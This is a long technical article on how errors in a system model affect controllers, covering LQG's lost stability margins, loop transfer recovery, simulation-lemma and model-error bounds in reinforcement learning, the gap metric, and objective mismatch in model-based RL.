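| Sensor noise σ | Promised cost | Stable range of gain ratios α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.7 | 0.75 to 1.25 |
| 0.1 | 38.4 | 0.933 to 1.032 |
| 0.01 | 35.4 | 0.952 to 1.003 |
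| 0 | 35.0 | 0.954 to 1 |

Reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the promised cost by 8 per cent but also lowers the tolerated excess by 90 per cent. If the actuator is really 1 per cent too strong, the design for the better sensor is unstable and its delivered cost is unbounded, while the design for the worse sensor remains stable. The lower limit hardly changes once σ is below 0.1.

A better sensor makes the controller more fragile only when the engineer recomputes the filter for it, because the closed-loop matrix contains the filter gain but not the noise level. If the engineer replaces a sensor with σ = 1 by one with σ = 0.1 and keeps the old filter, the system still tolerates the whole range from 0.75 to 1.25, and the cost falls from 62.7 to about 51. Recomputing the optimal filter lowers the cost further, to 38.4, but uses up the tolerance.

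### Why the aggressive filter is vulnerable

An actuator that is too strong gives the mass extra velocity without immediately changing its position. The estimate is then wrong by (0, 1), but the sensor doesn't reveal the error because the estimated position is still right. One step later, the extra velocity has carried the mass 1 unit too far, so the error is (1, 1).

The filter now receives a surprise of 1 in position. In the model, only a shock can cause this, and that shock would also have changed the velocity by 2. The filter therefore raises its velocity estimate by 2 when it should have raised it by 1. The estimate was too low by 1 and is now too high by 1, and at the next step the filter makes the same mistake in the other direction.

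With a perfect actuator, this swing would continue at a constant size. But the controller acts on the wrong velocity through the same faulty actuator, which adds a new error to the old one. If the actuator is too strong, the new errors make the swing grow.

With a noisier sensor, part of any surprise could be measurement error, so the filter corrects the velocity less and the swing shrinks. The sensor noise in the model thus happens to provide some protection against an actuator error that the model leaves out, and the optimal filter loses this protection as σ goes to 0.

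Hardt and Recht conclude that assuming noiseless measurements is dangerous because the optimal controller then relies too heavily on the model. They also conclude that improving the prediction part of a feedback system can make the system more sensitive to errors elsewhere. They address the warning to reinforcement learning researchers, since most papers in that field assume that the policy measures the state perfectly.

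### Doyle's counterexample

Their example is a discrete-time relative of one John Doyle published in 1978. Doyle worked in continuous time, where LQR has guaranteed margins. He showed, in a note whose entire abstract is "There are none," that this guarantee disappears when a Kalman filter supplies the state.

The question came out of a research programme that Honeywell ran for the US Navy. The programme began in 1974 to turn optimal control into a practical design method, according to its final report, *Optimal Linear Control* (Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, 1979). The researchers at first assumed that they only needed to study policies that measure the complete state.

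Doyle's system is

dx/dt = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] x + (0, 1) u + (1, 1) w

y = x1 + v

The cost is the average of q(x1 + x2)² + u². The sensor noise has intensity 1, and the disturbance w has intensity s. Doyle calls this intensity σ, but here σ stands for sensor noise. The filter depends only on the ratio of the two noise levels, so raising s from 1 to 100 has the same effect on the design as making the standard deviation of the sensor noise ten times smaller.

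The control and filter problems are mirror images of each other, and their gains have the same form:

K = f (1, 1), with f = 2 + √(4 + q)

L = d (1, 1), with d = 2 + √(4 + s)

In continuous time, a closed loop is stable when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, and this requires every coefficient of the characteristic polynomial to be positive. With a gain ratio α, only the last two coefficients depend on α, and they give two necessary conditions:

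d + f − 4 + 2(α − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − α)df > 0

The second condition fails when α exceeds 1 + 1/(df), so the actuator can be at most 5.6 per cent too strong when q = s = 1, and at most 0.7 per cent too strong when q = s = 100. The first condition limits how weak the actuator can be, and that limit also approaches 1 as d and f grow. We can therefore make the tolerance in both directions as small as we like by increasing q and s.

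No choice of q and s makes this design robust, either. Both f and d are always above 4, so the tolerated excess is below 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. With exact measurements of both state variables, the same gain K keeps the system stable for every α above 2/f. At q = 1, the actuator can then have any strength above about 47 per cent of its assumed value.

Doyle also noted that the margins shrink as the control penalty gets smaller or the disturbance in the model gets larger. Control engineers had often used these two adjustments as ad hoc ways to make a design less sensitive.

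### It matters where the disturbance enters

The most unusual feature of Doyle's problem is that one disturbance pushes both state variables at once. Models more commonly have the disturbance enter where the actuator does, in the direction (0, 1). The table compares the two for q = 1. For reference, LQR guarantees a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

| Disturbance direction | Intensity s | Stable range of gain ratios α | Phase margin |
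|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in Doyle's example | 1 | 0.92 to 1.06 | 9° |
| (1, 1) | 10¹² | 0.90 to 1.0000002 | 18° |
| (0, 1), same as the actuator | 1 | 0.91 to 1.08 | 9° |
| (0, 1) | 10⁶ | 0.52 to 6.05 | 51° |
| (0, 1) | 10¹² | 0.47 to 167 | 61° |
| No filter, exact measurements | – | 0.47 and above | 62° |

Both versions are fragile at ordinary noise levels, but raising the noise intensity has opposite effects on the upper limit on actuator strength. With noise in Doyle's direction, the tolerance for a stronger actuator vanishes, while with noise in the actuator's direction, (0, 1), the LQR margins return almost completely. The margins return for the same reason as they do for the mass with a position sensor. An actuator error affects the system in the same way as a disturbance in that direction, so a filter designed for the disturbance also makes the right kind of correction for the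 actuator error.

The same system allows wider margins. A PID controller, which acts on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, also receives only the position reading. With standard tuning rules for this kind of system, it is stable for every α above 0.33 and has a phase margin of 46 degrees.

### Restoring the margins with fictitious noise

Doyle ended his note by suggesting that engineers could make the filter less optimal by adding fictitious noise to the model. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned this into a procedure, later known as loop transfer recovery, that recovers the properties of full-state feedback in the limit. According to *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025), the counterexample prompted much research in the 1980s on restoring the margins.

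The change is small. For a system with one actuator, we replace the disturbance covariance W in the filter design by

W + n BBᵀ

which adds fictitious noise of variance n in the actuator's direction, and leave the controller gain K alone. As n grows, the margins approach those of the policy that measures the full state.

We can try this on the mass with a perfect position sensor and K = (1, 2), where the optimal filter tolerated no excess actuator strength. Fictitious noise of variance 1 changes the filter gain from (3, 2) to about (2.4, 1.4). The loop then tolerates an actuator 6.9 per cent too strong, but the cost under a perfect model rises from 35 to 39. Raising n without limit increases the tolerance to 14 per cent and the cost to 44. The tolerance stays below the 33 per cent available with exact measurements because, in discrete time, the estimate always lags behind the effect of the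 latest action.

*About the loss of robustness of the LQG/LTR compensator* (Ursu and Toader, 2026) lists two conditions for full recovery with the standard continuous-time procedure. The system must have as many sensors as actuators, and the transfer function from the actuators to the sensors must have no zeros in the right half of the complex plane. As n grows, the filter begins to contain an inverse of that transfer function. A zero in the right half-plane would make the inverse unstable, so the procedure could not reach its limit.

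The fictitious noise makes the estimate less accurate, and Harvey and colleagues describe n as a trade-off between stability margins and accuracy. The table above suggests how large the loss of accuracy can be. At an intensity of 10¹², the filter multiplies the gap between measured and predicted position by about a million to correct the velocity, so it amplifies every measurement error by the same factor. Lee and colleagues add that even with enough data to make the estimated model accurate, the filter still falls short of the LQG optimum because it was designed for the wrong noise.

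Recovery also protects against only the kind of error it was designed for. Ursu and Toader reproduce figures for a model of an active car suspension whose mass differs from the assumed value.

| Design | Tolerated increase in mass | Tolerated decrease in mass |
|---|---|---|
| LQR with exact measurements | 382% | 100% |
| LQG | 3.31% | 100% |
| LQG with loop transfer recovery | 523% | 0% |

The recovery procedure fixed the LQG design's weakness with heavier cars but created a new one with lighter cars. An engineer who tested only heavier cars would have recorded a large improvement.

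### How much should the example worry us?

Lee and colleagues call their version of Doyle's example contrived, with no immediate physical application, but say that similar sensitivities are common in systems that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. Poor margins also occur in real design work. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) describes attempts to compute LQG controllers for LIGO, which uses lasers to detect gravitational waves and must keep its mirrors precisely aligned. Every LQG controller that outperformed the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin, and the margins got worse as the design put more weight on how far away the detector can observe merging neutron stars. The proposed solution adds an explicit limit on how strongly the loop may amplify disturbances at any frequency, which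 makes robustness part of the optimisation problem.

Recht is much more pessimistic in *At least it's an ethos?*, where he calls the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion". He thinks LQR is the only optimal control problem of reasonable complexity that is both solvable and robust, and that its robustness disappears as soon as the policy has to account for measurement uncertainty. He acknowledges that designers can build robustness into the problem, but says this is costly, difficult and seldom taught. He argues that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulations and pilot programmes.

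The calculations above support a weaker claim. LQG guarantees no stability margin, and its optimal policies can be extremely fragile, but how fragile they are depends on the noise model. In many problems, a designer can recover most of the margin for a known loss of performance. Doyle also drew a more modest conclusion than Recht did, which was that designers who use LQG have to test the margins of each design, as designers using older methods always had.

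## How much can a small error in transition probabilities cost over a long horizon?

In the control problems above, the state could grow without limit, and the cost grew with it. Most reinforcement learning theory instead assumes that rewards are bounded and that later rewards count for less. These assumptions cap the damage a model error can do, but the cap rises as the horizon gets longer.

### Markov decision processes

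A Markov decision process, or MDP, has a set of states, a set of actions and a reward for each action in each state. It also has transition probabilities P(s′|s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. These depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there.

With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The value of a policy, V, is the expected sum of its discounted rewards. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). This number is the effective horizon, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Lobel and Parr (2024) mention in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that discounting is equivalent to a chance of 1 − γ that everything ends at each step, so the effective horizon is also the expected number of steps.

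### A machine that can break

A factory owner can run a machine at normal speed, which earns 0.9 per hour, or at high speed, which earns 1 per hour. High speed also wrecks the machine with probability ε each hour, and a wrecked machine never earns anything again.

Suppose the true ε is 0.01. If the owner tries high speed for 100 hours, there is a 37 per cent chance of seeing no breakdown. If none occurs, the observed frequency is 0, and certainty equivalence treats that estimate as exact. High speed then looks better in every respect, so the computed policy always uses it.

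The true value of running at high speed satisfies V = 1 + γ(1 − ε)V, which gives

V = 1/(1 − γ + γε)

With γ = 0.99, the model predicts a value of 100 but the policy earns 50.25, so the disappointment is 49.75. Normal speed, the best policy, would have earned 90, so the loss is 39.75. The policy earns about half the predicted value because a breakdown is as likely each hour as the end of the process, which roughly halves the expected running time.

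Subtracting the delivered value from the promised 1/(1 − γ) gives the disappointment for any γ and ε:

γε/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε))

When ε is much smaller than 1 − γ, this is roughly ε/(1 − γ)². The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared because a longer horizon means more hours in which the machine can break and more income to lose when it does. In the table, ε stays at 0.001 while the horizon grows.

| γ | Promised | Delivered | Normal speed | Disappointment | Loss |
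|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.91 | 9 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91.0 | 90 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 500 | 900 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 909 | 9,000 | 9,091 | 8,091 |

From the first row to the second, the horizon grows tenfold and the disappointment grows a hundredfold. After that the growth slows, because the disappointment can't exceed the promise.

In the first two rows, high speed is the better choice, so the owner loses nothing by trusting the model, even though its predicted value is too high. High speed becomes the worse choice once ε exceeds (1 − γ)/(9γ), which is about 1 in 900 for γ = 0.99 and 1 in 9,000 for γ = 0.999.

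For a fixed γ, a small enough error does not harm the decision. This changes if the owner cares about average income over an unlimited future, the kind of objective used in the control examples. The model predicts that high speed earns an average of 1, but for every ε above zero the machine eventually breaks and the average is 0. Normal speed earns 0.9, so, as with the shift register, no error is small enough to be safe.

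### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma limits how far any policy's value in the model can be from its value in reality. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the first proof to Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the model's rewards be wrong by at most ε_R. For its transition probabilities, add up the absolute errors over all possible next states, and let ε_T be the largest such total. In the form that Lobel and Parr give, the lemma is

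|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

where V̂ is the policy's value in the model. Reward errors are much less serious than transition errors, since they only add up over the horizon. An owner who overestimates hourly income by 0.01 is disappointed by 1 when γ = 0.99, compared with 49.75 for missing a 0.01 chance of breakdown.

In the machine example the model overstates the chance of survival by ε and understates the chance of a breakdown by ε, so ε_T = 2ε. The lemma then allows a disappointment of γε/(1 − γ)² = 99, twice the true figure. Lobel and Parr trace the slack to the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a further ε of the probability at every step. After enough steps it has misplaced more than all of it. They track the overlap between the two distributions over states instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, and this leads to the bound

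|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

With ε_R = 0 and ε_T = 2ε, the right side equals the machine's disappointment, so no bound in terms of these quantities can be tighter. Lobel and Parr prove this with the same two states, but they put the leak in the model instead of in reality. The improvement matters most over long horizons. For γ = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, the exact bound is 909, while the original lemma allows an error of 9,990, even though no value can exceed 1,000.

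The machine also attains their bound for a fixed number of steps without discounting. Over 100 hours with ε = 0.01, the predicted total reward at high speed is 100, but the true expected total is 63.4.

The lemma uses the largest error over all states and actions, but people who train models usually measure the average error on their data. If only 1 per cent of the recorded hours were at high speed, the average error would be 0.0002, while the largest would still be 0.02. The survey gives a version of the lemma for average errors, with an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

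### From disappointment to loss

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two worlds, so it limits the disappointment directly. To limit the loss, we can split it into three parts:

loss = (true value of the best policy − the model's value for it) + (the model's value for the best policy − promised value) + disappointment

For the machine with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0 − 10 + 49.75 = 39.75. The middle term is never positive, because the chosen policy has the highest value under the model. The lemma bounds each of the other two terms, so the loss is at most twice the lemma's bound.

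The loss comes close to this limit only if the model undervalues the best policy about as much as it overvalues the chosen one. Suppose two machine settings both earn 1 per hour. The first never breaks the machine and the second breaks it with probability 0.0002, but the model assumes 0.0001 for both and so rates them equally. An owner who picks the second loses 1.94, and twice the exact bound is 1.96.

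### The model-error theorem

Hardt and Recht present a theorem that measures the model's error differently. Let V* be the value of the best policy in the real system. For each state and action, compute the expected V* at the next step, once with the model's probabilities and once with the true ones, and let δ be the largest difference. If the model has the correct rewards, then

loss ≤ 2γδ/(1 − γ)²

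The proof uses Q-values. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and Q̂ is the same quantity computed in the model.

1. The Bellman operator takes a guess at the Q-values and returns an updated guess: the reward now, plus γ times the expected value of the action that looks best at the next step. It is a contraction, which means that if two guesses differ by at most d, their updates differ by at most γd.
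2. Updating Q* with the true probabilities leaves it unchanged, so updating it with the model's probabilities changes it by at most γδ. By step 1, the next update changes it by at most γ²δ, then γ³δ, and so on. The updates converge to Q̂, so Q̂ and Q* differ by at most γδ/(1 − γ). Call this limit e.
3. The policy picks the action with the highest Q̂. The best action may look worse than it is by e and another may look better by e, so the chosen action can be worse by 2e. Repeating this at every step costs at most 2e/(1 − γ).

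Singh and Yee prove the third step separately in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*. A small example attains the bound. If two actions give rewards of 2e and 0 without changing the state, and the estimates make them look equally good, then always choosing the worse action loses 2e per step.

When the errors are in state values instead of Q-values, the bound is 2γe/(1 − γ). It can also be attained, although the course notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* call it quite likely loose. Suppose staying in a state costs 2γe per step, and moving to a state with no further costs is free. If the estimated future cost is e too low for staying and e too high for moving, the two choices again look equal.

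### Only errors about the optimal value matter

Hardt and Recht call the theorem remarkable because it shows that limiting the prediction errors also limits the loss. They add that the only predictions that matter are those of V*. A model can therefore confuse two states completely without causing any loss if both states have the same optimal value. For the machine, δ is the missed probability times the fall in V*, or 0.01 × 90 = 0.9. If a breakdown led to a repair that lowered V* from 90 to 81, the same missed probability would give a δ of only 0.09.

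Ávila Pires and Szepesvári (2016), in *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models*, discuss a related bound that they trace to Ward Whitt's work in 1978. It replaces V* with the value function that the model itself computes:

loss ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) × the largest error in predicting the model's own value function

This form is easier to use because the engineer knows the model's value function and can compare predictions of it with data. It also has one fewer factor of 1/(1 − γ), although the values grow with the horizon and can restore that factor. For the machine, the error is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

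A close match between a model's optimal value and the true one doesn't show that the model leads to good decisions. If normal speed earned 0.999 per hour, the best achievable value would be 99.9, almost exactly the predicted 100, yet the owner would still choose high speed and get 50.25.

### How loose are the bounds?

The table applies each bound to the machine with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

| Bound | Quantity it limits | Bound | Actual |
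|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation lemma, original form | Disappointment | 99 | 49.75 |
| Lobel and Parr | Disappointment | 49.75 | 49.75 |
| Twice the Lobel and Parr bound | Loss | 99.5 | 39.75 |
| Bound discussed by Ávila Pires and Szepesvári | Loss | 198 | 39.75 |
| Theorem in Hardt and Recht | Loss | 17,820 | 39.75 |

The last figure is about 450 times the actual loss. Since no policy can lose more than 100 here, the theorem's bound doesn't narrow the range of losses the owner could face. The proof allows for a loss of 178 at each of 100 steps, but one hour at high speed followed by normal speed loses 0.79, and the discounted running time is about 50 hours.

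For other problems the theorem is almost exact. Hardt and Recht give no such example, but we can build one with γ = 0.99. A worker chooses at every step between a task that pays 0.5 and one that pays 0.403. Neither task changes anything, so the better one is worth 50 and the worse one 40.3. The model makes two mistakes:

- It predicts that each task moves the worker permanently to a new job, a different one for each task. Both of these jobs really exist and pay 0.5 for ever, so they are also worth 50 and the confusion adds nothing to δ.
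- It assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance per step that the job reached through the better task ends in permanent unemployment. It assumes the same chance that the other job leads to a permanent position paying 1. Each of these errors shifts the expected V* by 0.0005.

Over the horizon, the errors add up to about 0.05 in each direction, just enough to make the worse task look better. In reality the worker never moves to a new job, so the policy faces the same choice at every step and picks the worse task each time. The loss is 9.7, and the theorem's upper bound is 19,800 × 0.0005 = 9.9.

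Ávila Pires and Szepesvári prove that a more general version of their bound is tight, but the "model" in their example has entries of −1 where probabilities should be. The worker's problem gives an example with genuine probabilities. Suppose the two new jobs pay 0.400 and 0.402, the model is right about both, and the worse task pays 0.302. Both tasks then look worth 40.1, and the model's error in predicting its own values is 0.1. Choosing the worse task loses 19.8, which equals the bound.

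### When the states are continuous

The simulation lemma is of little use for systems like the mass on a line. Without noise, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap at all if the model's predicted position is off by a millimetre. The error ε_T is then 2, its largest possible value, and it would be the same if the prediction were off by a kilometre.

Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, study how a model must approach the true one for the loss to vanish. For discounted costs, convergence in the lemma's sense is enough under mild assumptions. Weak convergence is less demanding and requires only that the model's average of every bounded continuous function approach the true average. Under it, a millimetre counts as a smaller error than a kilometre. Models learned from data typically converge only weakly, and the loss is then guaranteed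 to vanish only under further restrictions on the dynamics and the measurements.

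## Why do models that predict equally well lead to controllers that behave differently?

The bounds in the previous section measure a model's quality by the accuracy of its predictions. Under feedback, a tiny prediction error can determine whether the loop is stable, while a huge one can make almost no difference. A model that predicts well without feedback may therefore be a poor one for designing a controller.

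### Three systems, with and without feedback

The textbook *Feedback Systems*, by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, illustrates this with three systems, and JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through them in code:

P1 = 100/(s + 1)

P2 = 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

P3 = 100/(s − 1)

These are transfer functions in continuous time, with s in place of the earlier z. P1 stands for dy/dt = −y + 100u, so the output y decays when the action u is zero. P2 is P1 with two filters in front of it, each smoothing the action over about 0.025 seconds. P3 stands for dy/dt = y + 100u, so its output grows when u is zero.

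Under a constant action of 1, the outputs of P1 and P2 both rise to 100 and never differ by more than 4.5 on the way. JuliaControl adds measurement noise with a standard deviation of 2 and notes that it would then be very difficult to tell which of the two models fits the data better. Under the same action, the output of P3 grows without limit.

Unit feedback sets u = r − y, where r is the target. To find the closed-loop eigenvalues, we add the numerator of each transfer function to its denominator and solve for the values of s that make the sum zero. For P1 this gives s + 101 = 0, and for P3 it gives s + 99 = 0. For P2, after multiplying by 1,600 to clear the decimals, it gives

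s³ + 81s² + 1,680s + 161,600 = 0

A cubic with positive coefficients is stable only if the product of its two middle coefficients exceeds the last. Here the product is 81 × 1,680 = 136,080, which is too small, so the cubic is not stable.

| System | Output after 2 seconds of constant action | Closed-loop eigenvalues | Final output under feedback, for a target of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 86.5 | −101 | 0.990 |
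| P2 | 85.8 | −83.9 and 1.5 ± 43.9i | none, the oscillation grows |
| P3 | 639 | −99 | 1.010 |

The filters in P2 hardly affect slow signals, such as a constant action. But P2 reverses the sign of an oscillation of 6.5 cycles per second and makes it 19 per cent larger. Feedback subtracts the output, so it reinforces this oscillation instead of damping it. For P3, the feedback pulls the output back 100 times as strongly as the output pushes itself away, so it matters little that P1 decays and P3 grows.

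P2 is stable when the feedback is weaker than 84 per cent of the strength used here, and JuliaControl reports a reasonably well-damped response at 20 per cent. P1 is therefore a good enough model of P2 for designing a cautious controller, but not an aggressive one.

### Measuring distance by what feedback does

For controller design, P1 is closer to P3 than to P2. Comparing their outputs directly gives the opposite ranking. If we feed two systems the same oscillation and define the distance between them as the largest difference between their outputs over all frequencies, JuliaControl calculates a distance of 4.84 between P1 and P2 and an infinite distance between P1 and P3.

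The gap metric corrects this. In Glenn Vinnicombe's version, the ν-gap, we take the complex numbers p and q that describe how the two systems respond at a given frequency and compute

|p − q| / √((1 + |p|²)(1 + |q|²))

The gap is the largest value of this formula over all frequencies, and it is always between 0 and 1. The denominator shrinks differences between large responses because those differences matter little under feedback. Unit feedback turns a response p into p/(1 + p), so responses of 100 and 50 become 0.99 and 0.98, and the formula gives the original pair a distance of only 0.01. Responses of 1 and 0.5 become 0.50 and 0.33, and the distance between the original pair is 0.32.

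The gap is 0.02 between P1 and P3 and 0.89 between P1 and P2. The larger gap comes from frequencies around 10 cycles per second, where P1's response has size 1.5 and P2's has size 0.4.

The formula alone is sometimes misleading. If we replace the 100 in P1 and P3 with 0.01, the formula again gives 0.02, but unit feedback is now far too weak to stop P3's output from growing. The full definition therefore adds a second condition, which sets the gap to 1 for such pairs.

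A controller that stabilises one system with a margin m (the normalised coprime factor margin, also a number between 0 and 1) is guaranteed to stabilise every system whose gap from the first is smaller than m. Unit feedback around P1 has a margin of 0.71, so the guarantee covers P3 but not P2. *Distance measures, RS conditions and RP guarantees* (Papageorgiou and Lanzon, 2006) shows that a smaller distance also guarantees a larger remaining margin and a smaller change in closed-loop performance. A large gap doesn't prove that a controller will fail. With the feedback at 20 per cent strength, the margin around P1 is only 0.21, but the controller still stabilises P2.

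### What a working controller hides

Engineers often have to collect data while a controller is running, because the system would be unsafe without one. No matter how much of this data they collect, more than one model may still fit it.

When the system x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + w(t) from the first section runs under the policy u(t) = −1.5x(t), the recorded data follow x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t). Any model x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t) with a − 1.5b = 0.5 fits these data as well as the true model does, and its predictions will stay just as good as long as the policy stays the same. The table shows what happens when an engineer computes a new optimal policy from each of four such models, with noise of variance 1 and almost no penalty on actions.

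| Fitted a | Fitted b | New policy | Promised cost | Delivered cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (true) | 1 (true) | u = −2x | 1 | 1 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | u = −2.5x | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | u = −4x | 1 | unbounded |
| 0.5 | 0 | u = 0 | 1.33 | unbounded |

In the last model, the action has no effect. The system stayed steady in the recorded data only because the old controller was working, but in the model it stays steady without control, so the computed policy switches the controller off.

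Recht gives the general version in the lecture post *Reticulating Splines* (2026). For a policy u = −Kx and any matrix E of the right size,

A − BK = (A + EK) − (B + E)K

so the data cannot distinguish A and B from A + EK and B + E. He concludes that the parameters of a closed-loop system can't be identified, and that roboticists are stuck with guesses because an expensive robot always runs with its low-level controllers on.

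That conclusion is too strong because the argument assumes a fixed linear policy and no other input. If the engineer adds a small random number r(t) to every action, the data follow x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + br(t) + w(t), and ordinary regression recovers b. Changing the policy also works. Under u = −1.8x, the data show that a − 1.8b = 0.2, and the only solution to this and the earlier equation is a = 2 and b = 1.

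In another post, *Purposeful Predictions* (2026), Recht adopts a definition of simulation from a 1975 textbook by the industrial engineer Robert Shannon. Under that definition, the purpose of a simulation is to understand a system or to evaluate different strategies for running it. All four models in the table forecast equally well under the existing strategy, but only the first is right about every other strategy. An engineer needs the model to evaluate those other strategies.

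### Choosing experiments for the task

Identification for control is the branch of control engineering that designs experiments around the controller to be built. The engineer works out which model errors would degrade the closed loop and collects the data that would reveal them, rather than seeking the most accurate model overall.

A constant action is a poor way to tell P1 from P2, because their outputs differ by only a few per cent. An oscillation of 6.5 cycles per second is better, because P1 amplifies it by a factor of 2.4 and P2 by only 1.2. The two outputs are also a quarter of a cycle apart.

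An engineer who doesn't know the critical frequency in advance can start with a cautious controller, add some random excitation, fit a model to the resulting data, design a slightly more aggressive controller and repeat. The data then come from conditions close to those in which the next controller will operate.

Recht doubts that pairs like P1 and P2 are common. In *Small World Models* (2026), he calls Åström's example pathological and says that most small robotics demonstrations probably don't need sophisticated robust control, although complex aerospace systems do. The practical lesson he draws is to check for delays and noise between the command and the actual action, which is where P2's filters sit. He also reports that every robotics student he has spoken to says time spent on system identification improves performance enormously.

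### Objective mismatch in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers usually train a model to maximise its likelihood, the probability it assigns to the observed next states. They then use the model to choose actions that maximise reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called the difference between these two goals "objective mismatch" and tested how much it matters.

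In one study, researchers trained 1,000 neural network models of cartpole, a simulated pole balancing on a cart, and 2,400 of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. A planner used each model to control the task, and the researchers averaged its reward over 10 trials. They compared this reward with the likelihood each model assigned to three kinds of data: recordings of expert behaviour, data gathered during learning, and samples from the whole range of states. Likelihood on the expert data tended to rise with reward, but likelihood on samples from the whole range showed no clear trend.

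Part of the mismatch depends on where we measure accuracy, because a model can do badly on states that a good controller never visits without causing harm. But a second experiment shows that the problem remains even on relevant data. Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model that led to a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, to make the reward as low as possible without reducing the likelihood on data from its own runs. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. Likelihood therefore cannot rule out such a model, though this was a deliberate attack and doesn't tell us how often ordinary training produces one.

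A proposed remedy is to give more weight to training data near an expert's path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path beforehand. Training only on points very close to that path made the controller worse, because those points contained too little information about how to recover from small deviations.

The idea led to a large literature. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found 46 papers that propose solutions and sorted them into four groups:

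- Distribution correction reweights data to allow for differences between the model and reality, or between the old policy and the new one.
- Control as inference derives the training goals for both the model and the policy from a single probabilistic problem.
- Value equivalence trains the model to predict values correctly instead of states, which fits the earlier theorem that only errors about the optimal value matter.
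- Differentiable planning passes the final reward back through the planner to adjust the model directly.

Newer experiments show the same mismatch in larger models. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, studied a model that predicts its own internal summary of the next camera image. They trained it further on PushT, a simulated task of pushing a block to a target. The first round of extra training cut prediction error by 32 per cent and raised the planning success rate from 90 to 94.4 per cent. The error kept falling over the next four rounds, but the correlation between error and planning success across 15 saved versions of the model was −0.01. In a navigation task, cutting the error by 93 per cent brought no measurable gain.

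Each test used only 50 trajectories, and Cheung and He estimate that it could not detect differences smaller than about 4 to 7 percentage points. The flat result therefore rules out a large benefit from the later rounds but not a small one. The first round also shows that better accuracy sometimes helps, especially when the model is still poor.

More training can make control worse. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), which uses a simulated lunar lander, the reward could rise, peak and then collapse while prediction error kept falling. Earlier versions of the paper claimed that a score could pick the best version of the model without running it, but that claim has been withdrawn.

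*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) tests the link between prediction and task performance by training agents to predict observations that don't match what happened. Their predictions became much less accurate, yet they kept a substantial part of the improvement in task performance. Some of the benefit that researchers attribute to better prediction must therefore come from the additional training.

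### When a wrong model gives exactly the right action

As the first section noted, a model that predicts poorly can still yield the best policy. Suppose the true system is again x(t+1) = 2x + u + w, but the model is x(t+1) = 4x + 2u + w. The model doubles both the growth and the effect of the action. These errors cancel when choosing the action, so without a control penalty the optimal policy is still u = −2x.

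Malikopoulos (2026), in *When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control*, looks for general conditions under which this happens. He considers a noise-free, continuous-time system with a fully observed state and a fixed end time. The model starts from the same state as the real system and receives the same actions. Its cost adds a penalty for deviating from the real system's path.

At every moment, an optimal action minimises a quantity called the Hamiltonian:

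H = cost now + λᵀ × (rate of change of the state)

Here each entry of λ is how much the future cost would rise if one state variable were slightly larger. The extra penalty does not contain the current action, so it can affect the choice only through λ and the state.

The main theorem assumes that both Hamiltonians are convex in the action and that the allowed actions form a closed convex set, so any mixture of two allowed actions is also allowed. If the two Hamiltonians have the same slope at an action that is optimal for the real system, that action is also optimal for the model. If both Hamiltonians are also strictly convex, each has only one minimum, so the real system and the model have the same optimal action.

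A second theorem covers costs that are quadratic in the action, as in LQR. It assumes that the slopes match and that the model's optimal path coincides with the real one. Malikopoulos's sufficient condition for matching slopes is that the action affects both systems in the same way and λ is the same in both. Checking λ requires the true dynamics, which the engineer doesn't have, although Malikopoulos calls these conditions verifiable. The theorems therefore explain why a wrong model can work, but the engineer can't use them to test a particular model.

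His numerical example works for a simpler reason. The real system, dx/dt = 0.3x + 1.3u, is unstable and the model, dx/dt = −0.6x + 0.7u, is stable, yet their optimal actions agree at every moment. The cost contains a term that switches between +200u and −200u, which is large enough to determine the sign of the best action in both problems. The action must stay between −0.05 and 0.05, and these limits determine its size. The example doesn't meet the conditions of the second theorem, because the slopes and paths differ, but it shows that tight limits on the action can make a decision insensitive to the model.

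In *Reticulating Splines*, Recht describes a similar case from practice. A student in his seminar presented a paper on autonomous driving in which a simple, inaccurate model of the car's motion, updated at a low rate, performed as well as a more accurate one. Recht writes that a model has to be "perfect in exactly the right places", but that it is usually impossible to know those places in advance.

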